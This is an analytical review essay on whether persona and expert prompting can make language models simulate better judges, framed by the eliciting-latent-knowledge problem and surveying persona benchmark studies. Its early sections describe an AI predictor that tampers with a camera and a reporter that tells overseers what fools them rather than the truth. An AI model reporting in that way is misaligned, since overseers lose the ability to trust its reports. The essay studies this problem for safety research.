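# Expert and persona conditioning of language models as evidence about simulating better judges

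## What would it mean for a language model to simulate a better judge?

Persona conditioning means telling or training a language model to answer as a particular kind of speaker, such as a physician, a careful reasoner or a ten-year-old. People mostly do it hoping for better answers, but it also bears on a problem in AI safety. Developers train models partly on human judgments, so a model may end up predicting what a human judge would say, mistakes included. If describing a wiser judge were enough to make the model predict that judge instead, its answers could be better than the judgments it learned from. Experiments with personas test the first steps of that idea.

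A language model starts out as a text predictor. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues a forum thread or a legal brief in whatever manner the opening suggests. Most people only use assistant models, which developers make by further training a base model to follow instructions and answer helpfully. People usually steer either kind by prompting, which puts text before the answer and leaves the parameters unchanged, or by fine-tuning, which changes the parameters through additional training on a smaller set of examples. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats both as forms of conditioning, since both change what the model predicts. Researchers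 can also steer a model by altering its internal activations while it runs.

Research in this area often uses two benchmarks. MMLU measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, so a model that repeats those misconceptions scores badly.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches through action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow,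 and one of them may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. But if the predictor outputs footage of a diamond *because* somebody will have tampered with the camera, it must represent the tampering somewhere inside it.

So developers might train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. People would supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough for them to be sure what happened. But two quite different reporters would answer all of those examples correctly. A direct reporter (Christiano and colleagues call it a "direct translator") converts the predictor's own representation of the room into human terms. A human simulator uses the footage and the actions to work out what a person watching would conclude, and answers with that.

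The labelers were right on every training example, so the direct reporter and the human simulator give identical answers and get the same loss, the error score that training reduces. The data therefore doesn't favor direct reporting. If the labelers sometimes made mistakes, the data would favor the human simulator, because it would reproduce those mistakes while the direct reporter would be penalized for answering correctly.

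The human simulator and the direct reporter give different answers when the footage fools the person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions to the problem, compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The footage is the same in both worlds, so the human simulator says both times that the diamond is still there, while the direct reporter says it is there in the first world and gone in the second.

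The same review gives a second example that bears on any accuracy figure. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace in the footage. A direct reporter treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost alike. A human simulator correctly reports the theft on the first nine attempts, then reports on the tenth that the diamond is safe. A test covering only the first nine attempts would give it a perfect score.

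An ordinary chatbot poses the same puzzle. Christiano and colleagues expected that as models become more capable and their workings harder to understand, it would become harder to tell whether a model's output reflects what the model represents as true or predicts what a human would say. Researchers have since looked inside models for a representation of the truth that is separate from the model's answer, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023).

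### Picking a better judge

If training does produce a simulator, one response is to accept this and have it simulate a better judge. This judge is an idealized overseer, an imagined person with more knowledge, time or care than the people who supplied the training judgments.

A post titled *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a precise version. Write ω for the observations, s for a possible course of events in the world, and O(s) for what a person would observe if s happened. The idealized human answers question q with

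HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

She considers every course of events that fits what she saw, assigns each the correct probability, and uses those probabilities to answer the question. Real people do this badly, and the hope in the post is that training could target this ideal rather than people's approximation of it. But she has only the observations and her own picture of how the world works, so a fake that matches every observation she expects from a real diamond would fool her too.

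Christiano and colleagues try three stronger judges, and break each one.

They begin with a human operator who plans the tampering herself and then labels the result. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the training example wrong, as the designers wanted. But a reporter that simulates a more diligent observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets every such example right. It still fails when an attack relies on a fact about transistors that no human understands.

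The next candidate is a human whose AI assistants do science for her and teach her the results. This considerably expands what she can judge. But ordinary training may pick up some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process that has to explain itself to a person, and then the predictor would still know things the judge does not. The last candidate adopts whatever picture of the world predicts the footage best. That picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case she cannot label anything.

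Each improvement delays the point at which the judge gets fooled, but none eliminates it. How bad this is depends on the standard. Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy that fails in a single plausible case, because they want one that works however capable the AI becomes. Someone with a more modest aim could be satisfied with a judge that isn't fooled until much later.

A bigger difference between these proposals and a persona prompt is that the operator and the assisted human would produce better labels. A persona prompt names a better judge but supplies none of her labels, so the model has to infer her answers from whatever it learned elsewhere.

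Hubinger and colleagues defend something close to this second approach. They propose getting useful work from a predictive model by conditioning it on situations in which humans would have produced better work. They intend this for the case where nobody has solved the problem of the diamond. In their example, they gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it wrote an introduction to a report that "presents a full solution". They took only one sample for each prompt, so this is an anecdote, and the second text is more confident but doesn't visibly contain any more of a solution. They acknowledge that nobody can tell from it whether the model made its best attempt.

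The reason they give applies to every expert prompt. We can condition a predictor only on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond, and not directly on facts, such as the diamond being there. Likewise, "You are an expert in biology" conditions the model on text that calls someone an expert. Real experts write some of that text, and novelists, salesmen and cranks write the rest. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence that would be hard to fake, such as a reliable web address, a date, or independent reviews. They also point out that a model that predicts what people today would write will predict that they fail at whatever nobody today can do, even if the model itself could do it.

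### Text as a mixture of speakers

A short formula makes it easier to say what a persona can and cannot change. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human text as a mixture over the people who might have written it. With a sum in place of their integral, and "answer" for their "utterance", it reads:

p(answer | context) = Σ p(speaker | context) × p(answer | speaker, context), summed over speakers.

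The first factor is how probable each speaker is, given the text so far. The second is how probable the answer is, given that speaker. Kang and colleagues include a speaker's beliefs, goals and emotions as well as their profession. If a question about whether sugar makes children hyperactive appears on a parenting forum, the first factor assigns most of the probability to parents, so the prediction will resemble what parents say. Adding "I am a pediatrician" shifts probability toward pediatricians.

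In this picture, a persona changes only the first factor, and the model's estimate of what pediatricians say about sugar stays the same. (Strictly, the added sentence is also part of the context in the second factor, but it should add little once the speaker is fixed.) Fine-tuning on pediatricians' actual answers can change the second factor as well.

The formula is a weighted average over speakers, so on any given question the probability of a correct answer cannot exceed that of the best speaker in the sum. If most of the weight is already on good speakers, a persona can raise that probability only slightly, and putting numbers into the formula shows how slightly. An idealized overseer never wrote anything, so the model has no text of hers to learn from and would have to construct her answers by generalizing from people who did write. How well it could simulate her depends on how well it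 generalizes, which the formula doesn't tell us.

There is a decent case that real base models work this way. Kang and colleagues argue that next-token training on representative text pushes a model toward exactly this mixture. They compared seven open-weight models of 7 to 24 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. The base versions assigned human replies in a dialogue about the same probability as their own samples, while the tuned versions assigned their own outputs much higher probability than human replies. This is evidence about imitating conversation, but it doesn't show whether the imitated speakers get their facts right.

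Assistant models fit this account less well. Kang and colleagues hold that instruction tuning makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, so a persona prompt would have much less effect. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a milder claim in *The Persona Selection Model*, that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. There is some evidence that what the model learned in pre-training survives. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that activation directions extracted early in pre-training still steered the same traits in the finished assistant.

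This account is still a hypothesis, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says the same of the claim that models simulate the personas in their data. Hubinger and colleagues think that modeling speakers alone could never be enough, because what a person writes depends on the world she is responding to, so a good predictor has to model that world too. The formula is best treated as a way to keep track of the parts of the account.

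### Three ways to beat the people in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which imitation can produce a model better than the best speaker in the mixture. A model transcends its sources when R(model) > max R(fᵢ), where R(f) is the average score of a source f. In other words, it scores higher than the best single person who supplied data. This cannot happen if every contributor is equally likely to answer every question and the model imitates them perfectly. The model then outputs the plain average of their answers, so its score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Transcendence therefore requires either that some contributors are more likely than others to answer certain questions or that the model departs from perfect imitation.

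*Selection* shifts the model's output toward the better judges already present in its data. On a single question it can at most match the best of them. Over a whole exam it can beat every one of them, because the lawyer can answer on law and the cryptographer on ciphers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state what this requires when there are two experts, a and b:

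E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

where, for each question, r is an expert's expected score and g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert. People must, on the whole, write more about the things they are better at. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists the same tendency among its mechanisms, under the name of specialization.

*Error averaging* beats individual judges by canceling mistakes that they do not share. Zhang and colleagues show how a model can do this without an explicit vote. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its answers. At low temperature, the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from. This filters out scattered errors but not a misconception that most people hold.

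*Extrapolation* covers judgments that are better than selection and error averaging can explain. Abreu and colleagues have a related category, generalization, in which a model combines one expert's fact with another's to answer a question that neither expert could. This is a modest form of extrapolation. If an overseer recognized a fake diamond that would deceive every living person, that would be a much more ambitious form, and success at combining facts is weak evidence for it.

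### Four claims

"A persona can make a model simulate a better judge" runs together at least four claims, which need different evidence.

1. Conditioning changes the model's judgments at all. A measurable difference in its answers, in either direction, is enough.
2. Conditioning raises those judgments above the no-persona baseline, meaning the same model on the same task with no persona given.
3. Conditioning raises them above the best people in the data. To show this, someone has to know how good those people were, and rule out selection across topics and the canceling of errors before crediting the model with anything further.
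4. The gain persists where nobody can check the answer. This is the claim that matters for the diamond.

Nearly all persona studies use questions with an answer key, because they can't measure accuracy without one. They compare the same model with and without a persona, which directly tests only the first two claims. The studies don't measure the people who wrote the training text. An answer key also normally exists because some person already knew the answer, so a model that gets the question right may only have moved toward simulating someone like that person. This holds even for TruthfulQA. A model that avoids a popular misconception has done better than the typical speaker, but plenty of people know that the misconception is false.

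The evidence is even further from establishing the fourth claim, because simulating a competent human and reporting the truth produce the same answers on questions that humans can check. Experimenters can partly get around this by giving the judge less information than they have themselves. They can then score answers that the judge could not have checked, but only within the limits of their own human knowledge.

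Failures on checkable questions are informative too. If an expert persona doesn't improve answers to exam questions that thousands of real experts have written about, it is hard to see why simulating an overseer who has never existed should work. But the persona may also fail to help because the assistant was already answering as well as it could.

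## Does telling a model that it is an expert make its answers more accurate?

In 2023 several research groups reported that models give better answers when the prompt describes an expert. The best-known method is *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). For each instruction, a model first writes a description of the person best suited to carry it out, and then a model answers the instruction with that description in its prompt. Xu and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 on a standard set of 52,000 instructions.

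Their main evidence was a comparison of answer quality. According to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the expert version received the higher rating 48.5% of the time. That is slightly less than half, so it counts as a win only if enough of the other comparisons were ties. The replication team measured accuracy on reasoning benchmarks instead and found an average gain of 1%. The p-value was .21, meaning that if the method did nothing at all, a difference this large would still turn up about one time in five. (Their text calls the gain "significant", which must be a slip.)

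A less obvious problem with the method is that a description written for one question can contain part of the answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) used the same method to write personas for *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, and they print the examples they gave the model. One instruction asks for five possible effects of deforestation. The matching expert is an environmental scientist who knows about its impact on biodiversity, climate change, soil quality, water resources and human health. Those five items give the model a draft answer before it starts responding. Any gain may come from this extra pass over the question rather than from the expert identity.

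Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, measured the accuracy of models given a role and no worked examples ("zero-shot"). One prompt assigned the model a role, a second had it take up the role, and the question came next. On most of twelve benchmarks, this produced more accurate answers than either the bare question or the question with an instruction to reason step by step. Kong and colleagues think that the role itself prompts the model to work through the problem in steps. It fits this explanation that the roles were not all experts. For puzzles about flipping coins, the role was a coin, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) mention in *Principled Personas*. Kong and colleagues also designed the role prompts by hand and tried several, whereas a bare question offers nothing to tune.

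*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) found that models did better when impersonating an expert in the question's subject than when impersonating an expert in another subject. But it did not test the same models without a persona. The physicist persona may have helped on physics questions, or it may have done nothing while the historian persona made the model worse at physics.

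Luz de Araujo and colleagues found this fault elsewhere when they reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. They name three that had no baseline without a persona, including Salewski and colleagues' paper. In another, by Li and colleagues (2023), a stronger model processed the answers that the personas had produced, so any improvement may have come from the stronger model. Fifteen of the 21 papers tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which.

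### One hundred and sixty-two roles

A much broader test has a confusing history. In *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) put 2,457 MMLU questions to three fairly small open models (Flan-T5-XXL, Llama 2 7B and a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT), with and without one of 162 roles. They reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the control prompt.

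That gain did not look much like an effect of expertise. Roles such as friend and coworker tended to beat occupations. Telling a model that it was *talking to* a lawyer worked better than telling it that it *was* a lawyer. Roles that matched the subject of the question did no better, on the whole, than roles that didn't. If a persona works by shifting probability toward speakers who know the subject, the match should matter most. The prompts for two of the models also differed in more than the role, because only the role version included an instruction to expect "a role-playing context".

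In 2024 Zheng and colleagues published a revised version with two more authors and new models. Its title begins *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. It reverses the 2023 version's conclusion, so the earlier version is no longer good evidence for personas.

The revised experiment used 2,410 MMLU questions and nine open models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The 162 roles include mother, roommate, surgeon, blacksmith and "Legal Research AI". Each role had four wordings: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and both again with "Imagine" in front. That makes about 1.56 million answers per model, excluding the control, which was the question alone. Most of the models were told to reply with only the number of the option they chose.

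Zheng and colleagues analyzed the results with a mixed-effects regression, which splits each score into parts:

accuracy = level with no persona + effect of the role + effect of the model + noise.

The model term accounts for differences in accuracy between models, which leaves one estimate for each role. In the main regressions, which cover six of the nine models, no role did significantly better than having no role. Matching the role to the subject of the question raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

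This doesn't quite prove that the effect is zero. A score of around 70% on 2,410 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Asking every role the same questions makes the comparison more precise than that. The comparison would detect a gain of 20%, but it could still miss a real gain of half a point.

The revised paper also compares *which* questions the roles got right. With the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, each role got nearly the same questions right and wrong, so on most questions a model gave the same answer as a blacksmith as it did as a surgeon. The roles differed more in the older Flan-T5. Accuracy was most reliably associated with how closely the wording of the prompt resembled the wording of the question. That could reflect expertise, but it could equally reflect the effect of a few words that name the topic.

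### The best role for each question

In Zheng and colleagues' work, accuracy is far above the control if a question counts as correct whenever any of the 162 roles answers it correctly. This "best role per question" result seems to favor personas, but it does not by itself show that the model has a great deal of knowledge which the right persona would bring out.

Zheng and colleagues treat this score as an upper bound, and it is a very loose one. Take a model that knows nothing and guesses among four options, and suppose that each new wording of the prompt makes it guess afresh. The chance that at least one of n guesses is right is

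1 − (3/4)ⁿ.

If a model guesses independently among four options under each wording, the chance that at least one of ten wordings gets a question right is 94%. With 162 wordings it is practically certain. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the answers can therefore give a nearly perfect score to a model that is only guessing.

Real models aren't that ignorant, and their answers hardly change from role to role, so the inflation will be smaller, but it can still be substantial. Suppose a model gives the same answer in every role on four questions out of five, and guesses anew in each role on the fifth. An average role gets a quarter of those guesses right. Choosing the best role for each question gets all of them right, which raises the total score by 15 percentage points without any extra knowledge.

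If a surgeon persona brings out medical knowledge and didn't just score well by luck, it should also help on medical questions that weren't used to choose it. In the 2023 version, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the best role from the question alone, and also had Llama 2 pick its own role. The classifier's choices performed poorly, and Llama 2's were inconsistent. That is what we'd expect if much of the best-role score is luck, although the classifier may also have been too weak to find a real pattern.

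Even a real pattern would help only if someone could find it without already knowing the answers. The method needs an answer key to pick the role, but someone who wants to know whether the diamond is still in the vault has no answer key.

### Experts, names and favorite colors

Luz de Araujo and colleagues approached the question by asking what a persona *ought* to do. An expert persona should at least do no harm, and an irrelevant detail should make no difference. They turned both requirements into measurements. If M(p, T) is a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and ∅ stands for no persona, the Expertise Advantage is

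Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T).

The second measure, Robustness, is the lowest value of Adv among a group of irrelevant personas. One group consisted of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") and another of six favorite colors ("Your favorite color is green"). A robust model scores zero. The third measure, Fidelity, tests whether accuracy follows a persona's described level of education or specialization. The average effects were under one point per level.

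The study covered nine open models from 2024, three each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions with known answers, drawn from TruthfulQA, two sets of mathematics problems, logic puzzles and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Some expert personas stayed the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". For others, Gemma 2 27B generated a broad, a focused and a niche expert for each question, such as experts in physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions.

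The expert persona was harmless or helpful in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Many of these tasks count as harmless only because the difference was too small to be significant. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B with focused experts, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. With niche experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Averaged over all models and tasks, focused and niche experts produced a significant gain, but broad and fixed ones did not.

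That average gain is the best evidence in these studies that an expert persona can improve answers to questions that have an answer key, but it has the same weakness as *ExpertPrompting*. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the question as one about an elastic collision, which is often the first thing a student has to work out. Another set of questions tests whether a model will answer from a passage that contradicts what it already believes. For the persona-writing model, Luz de Araujo and colleagues included the example of an expert in applying information from text passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That persona contains an instruction for passing the test, so it is unsurprising that expert personas never hurt any model on that task. Comparing the niche expert with a plain sentence naming the topic would isolate the effect of the persona itself.

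Irrelevant details such as names and colors reduced accuracy more, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The share of tasks on which names or colors had a significant effect ranged from 14% (Qwen2.5 3B with colors) to 59% (Llama 3.1 70B with colors and Llama 3.1 8B with names).

Robustness can show harm by chance because it takes the *worst* of several personas, just as the best-role score takes the best. If colors had no real effect, any one color would still wrongly test as harmful about 2.5% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, and the worst of six independent colors would look harmful in 1 − 0.975⁶, or 14%, of tasks. For the worst of twelve names, the figure is 26%. So the lowest rate Luz de Araujo and colleagues report is about what chance could produce, but 59% is far higher. Their regression, which averages over names and colors instead of taking the worst, also showed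 a significant drop.

Their data also show that comparing an expert persona only with a bare question can be misleading. In 3 to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, the model did significantly worse with no persona than with *every one* of the irrelevant personas. Almost any extra sentence would have raised the score in those tasks, so an expert persona that beat the bare question might have done no better than a persona with a favorite color. Experiments need a no-persona baseline, but they should also include an irrelevant-persona baseline.

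Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or to answer without the persona first and then revise the answer in character. These measures made the models with 70 billion or more parameters more robust without harming their expert results, but they made smaller models worse.

### A lower score on MMLU

Hu and colleagues report that expert personas can themselves reduce accuracy. They tested six models, five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one larger mixture of smaller networks. Each persona was either a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician."), a paragraph of about 75 tokens or one of about 150. One model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the five-token label and 66.3% with the 150-token description. That model appears to be Qwen2.5 7B, which scores 71.7% in their main table.

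They scored MMLU without letting the model write anything. The prompt contained the persona, five worked examples and the question, and the model's answer was whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. This is a good way to measure what a model would answer immediately, but it can't detect any benefit a persona might have by making the model reason more carefully before answering.

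The details of the table make the fall harder to blame on expertise. Hu and colleagues had expert personas only for science and the humanities, so for social science and the remaining subjects they used "You are a helpful assistant" or a longer version of it.

| MMLU subjects | Persona | Qwen2.5 7B, without → with | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | science expert | 68.3 → 68.3 | 58.9 → 45.1 |
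| Humanities | humanities scholar | 63.6 → 63.6 | 65.1 → 50.6 |
| Social science | helpful assistant | 82.7 → 78.1 | 77.3 → 21.8 |
| Other | helpful assistant | 76.4 → 70.7 | 74.2 → 68.0 |

In this table, the real expert personas don't lower Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy, and the entire fall comes from the helpful assistant persona. The paper's text doesn't match the table, because it reports a fall in all four groups. Mistral 7B, the third ordinary assistant model, lost 2.5 points in science and 0.2 in the humanities.

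Llama 3.1 8B did lose a lot of accuracy under both expert personas, but its social science score suggests another cause. Random guessing would score about 25%. Llama scored 21.8% when told it was a helpful assistant, and that phrase is very unlikely to have erased its knowledge of the subject. More likely, the new system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, disrupted how the model picks an answer letter. Llama also has a default system prompt, which the no-persona baseline kept. Removing that prompt without replacing it lowered the model's score by 4.4 points, so part of the loss under a persona may come from removing the default prompt.

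Hu and colleagues also gave the models personas at random. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B scored 66.9% with random personas and 69.0% with matched ones, Mistral 7B scored 58.4% with both, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the random ones. Their result is therefore good evidence that a persona can lower accuracy on recall questions, but weak evidence that *expert* personas are especially likely to do so.

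Long expert personas raised scores in some categories of MT-Bench and lowered them in others. The benchmark consists of 80 open-ended conversations, which another model, Qwen3 32B, graded from 1 to 10. With the personas, grades rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning. They fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category has only ten conversations, and the standard errors are often around half a point, so most of these changes could be noise. Mistral 7B's overall grade fell from 8.74 to 7.16, which is too large a change to be noise.

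A "safety monitor" persona had a clearer effect. On 79 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, refusals rose by 14, from 53.2% to 70.9%. But refusing doesn't require knowledge, and the model was following the instruction in the long version of the persona to hold firm boundaries against harmful content.

### Sounding like an expert

MT-Bench has no fixed answer key for much of what it asks, and neither do most of the questions that people put to an assistant. Researchers therefore often have one model grade another's answers. This creates a particular problem for personas. Suppose, roughly, that a judge's grade is

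grade = a × correctness + b × expert style,

where style covers such things as length, headings, technical terms and careful caveats. An expert persona reliably changes the style, because real experts' writing looks different from other people's and the model has read a lot of it. If b is above zero, the grade can rise while correctness stays the same or even falls.

Style is sometimes part of what the user wants. Hu and colleagues give the example of an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, Qwen wrote two plain sentences and scored 7 out of 10. With a writer persona, it added a subject line, a polite opening and three numbered requests, and scored 9. The second email is probably better. But a numbered list in an answer about the causes of a disease is not evidence that the causes are right.

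In their appendix, Hu and colleagues describe a model misjudging its own answers. Mistral 7B answered mathematics questions with and without a mathematician persona, then scored each answer separately. It scored the persona answer higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when Qwen3 32B graded the mathematics section of MT-Bench, the persona lowered Mistral's average from 9.05 to 6.10. One question asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without the persona, Mistral correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one falls short. With the persona, it gave a confident calculation that arrived at nine outcomes. Qwen3 is also a model, but anyone can check that it was right on a question like this. Hu and colleagues conclude that Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step formatting.

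They then changed the procedure so that the judge saw both answers together, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The persona's answer won only if it won both times. This removes a preference for whichever answer comes first. It can't by itself remove a preference for length, because the longer answer is the same one in either order.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, measured six qualities of each answer separately instead of giving it a single grade. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology under four conditions. The first gave it no role, and the second used a generic line such as "You are an expert economist". The other two used one of 38 detailed role prompts. In one, a program picked the role whose text was most similar to the question, and in the other, Gemini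 Flash chose from a shortlist of similar roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each quality from 1 to 5, without being told which condition the answer came from.

| Condition | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by text similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.349 |
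| Role chosen with Gemini Flash | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The answers gained depth but lost clarity, and the average barely changed. Accuracy was about the same with the generic expert role and slightly lower with the detailed roles, which also produced substantially longer answers.

Roles did best where a professional manner is part of the help. On requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain when climbing stairs, the roles chosen with Gemini Flash averaged 4.403, compared with 4.376 for no role. On requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, the roles averaged 4.319, compared with 4.435 for no role.

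Even the accuracy scores are a model's ratings, since Xiao and colleagues had no answer key. They acknowledge that the judge model may favor length, structure or professional terminology. They also wrote the role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so some of the gain in "depth" may only mean that GPT-4o mini followed the prompts. If a bias toward such terminology also affected the accuracy ratings, it would have raised the personas' scores, yet those scores show no improvement. The judge clearly didn't reward jargon on every measure, though, because it rated the same answers lower for clarity.

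This may also explain why *ExpertPrompting* won many comparisons of quality but gained only 1% in accuracy, since the most reliable effect of describing an expert is to make the answer sound like an expert's.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked, how they scored it and which models they used.

| Study | Models | Scoring | Persona compared with none |
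|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | models of 2023 and earlier | accuracy on reasoning problems | better on most of 12 benchmarks |
| Zheng and colleagues, revised version | nine open models, up to 72 billion parameters | accuracy on MMLU, mostly option number only | no role significantly better |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | nine open models of 2024, up to 72 billion parameters | accuracy on 27 tasks | usually no significant harm, sometimes better |
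| Hu and colleagues | mostly 7 to 8 billion parameters | most probable letter on MMLU | worse |
| Hu and colleagues | the same | a model's grades on MT-Bench | better in some categories, worse in others |
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | a model's ratings | deeper, less clear, no more accurate |

The studies differ in whether they let the model reason before answering. If Kong and colleagues are right that a role works by prompting step-by-step reasoning, it can't work that way on a test that allows only an option number. Zheng and colleagues tested most of their models this way, and Hu and colleagues' MMLU test is even stricter. Both results are compatible with the gains of 2023, but they count against the idea that a persona gives a model better access to facts, because that should help even when the answer is a single letter.

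Hu and colleagues' broader explanation is that personas hurt performance on what a model learned in pre-training, such as facts and mathematics, and help with what it learned in its training as an assistant, such as format and refusals. This fits their own results reasonably well, but it fits Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results less well. In those results, expert personas helped or did no harm in history, which is mostly recall, and hurt or gave no help in physics and engineering.

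The amount of information in the persona matters too. A bare label such as "You are a lawyer" had no measurable effect on MMLU accuracy. The gains in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study came from personas that another model had written after reading the question. I expect much of that gain would remain if the prompt described the topic without mentioning an expert, but none of these studies included that comparison.

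The main counter-evidence is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), which reports that adding a role to a request for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy across tasks and model sizes. Removing the word "expert" from the role lowered accuracy, as did replacing it with "amateur". The removal is the more telling test because it changes the described competence but not the topic. If the result holds up, the expertise cue itself improves accuracy, at least when the model has room to reason. The paper also raises the question of whether role prompts still help models trained through reinforcement learning to reason without being asked.

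Zheng, Luz de Araujo, Hu and their colleagues all used open models released by early 2025, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so we can't assume these results hold for the strongest models of 2026. The trends within the studies don't settle whether they do. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from experts tailored to the question, but irrelevant details in the persona, such as a name or a color, hurt their accuracy no less. Among Hu and colleagues' models, those with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona.

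## Do answers get worse when the context signals low competence?

Expert personas may add little because an assistant model already answers as well as it can. Weak personas avoid this limit because a model can always do worse than its best. They are therefore a fairer test of whether a model represents competence as varying between speakers. If "You are ten years old" makes a model miss the questions that ten-year-olds miss, the model has learned who tends to know what. Without that knowledge, it has little chance of working out what an unusually wise judge would say.

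Accuracy can also fall because an assistant model treats a weak persona as a request for wrong answers. The model then only has to find the right answer and give a different one.

### Accuracy by level of education

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used six personas, from "uneducated" through primary, middle and high school to college and graduate level. None of them names a topic or asks for mistakes. The Fidelity measure compares the expected order of the personas with the order of their actual scores, using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is

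τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order and D is the number in the reverse order. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and no relationship gives about 0. Six personas make 15 pairs. If accuracy rises with every level except that the graduate persona scores slightly below the college one, 14 pairs are in order and one is reversed, so τ is 13/15, or about 0.87. The measure ignores the size of the gaps, so a difference of half a point counts as much as one of thirty.

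To screen out chance patterns, the researchers resampled the models' answers 10,000 times and counted a correlation only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. By that standard, the biggest Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models performed better with more educated personas in 51 to 88% of tasks. The smaller models in those families mostly showed no significant trend, and neither did the Qwen2.5 models, even the one with 72 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

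Fidelity to expertise was weaker. On most tasks, personas with expertise in the right field, a related field or an unrelated field all scored about the same. In 74 to 88% of tasks, scores showed no significant ordering from broad to focused to niche expert.

Across all models, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points with each step up in education, 0.8 with each step in specialization, and 0.2 with each step toward the right field. The specialization figure is hard to interpret because a niche persona also names the topic of the question. The education figure is easier to interpret, but it is small. Over five steps, it puts the uneducated persona only 3.5 points below the graduate one on tasks that include precalculus and law, where real people with those backgrounds would differ far more. The average includes models that did not respond to the persona, so the effect was probably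 larger in those that did.

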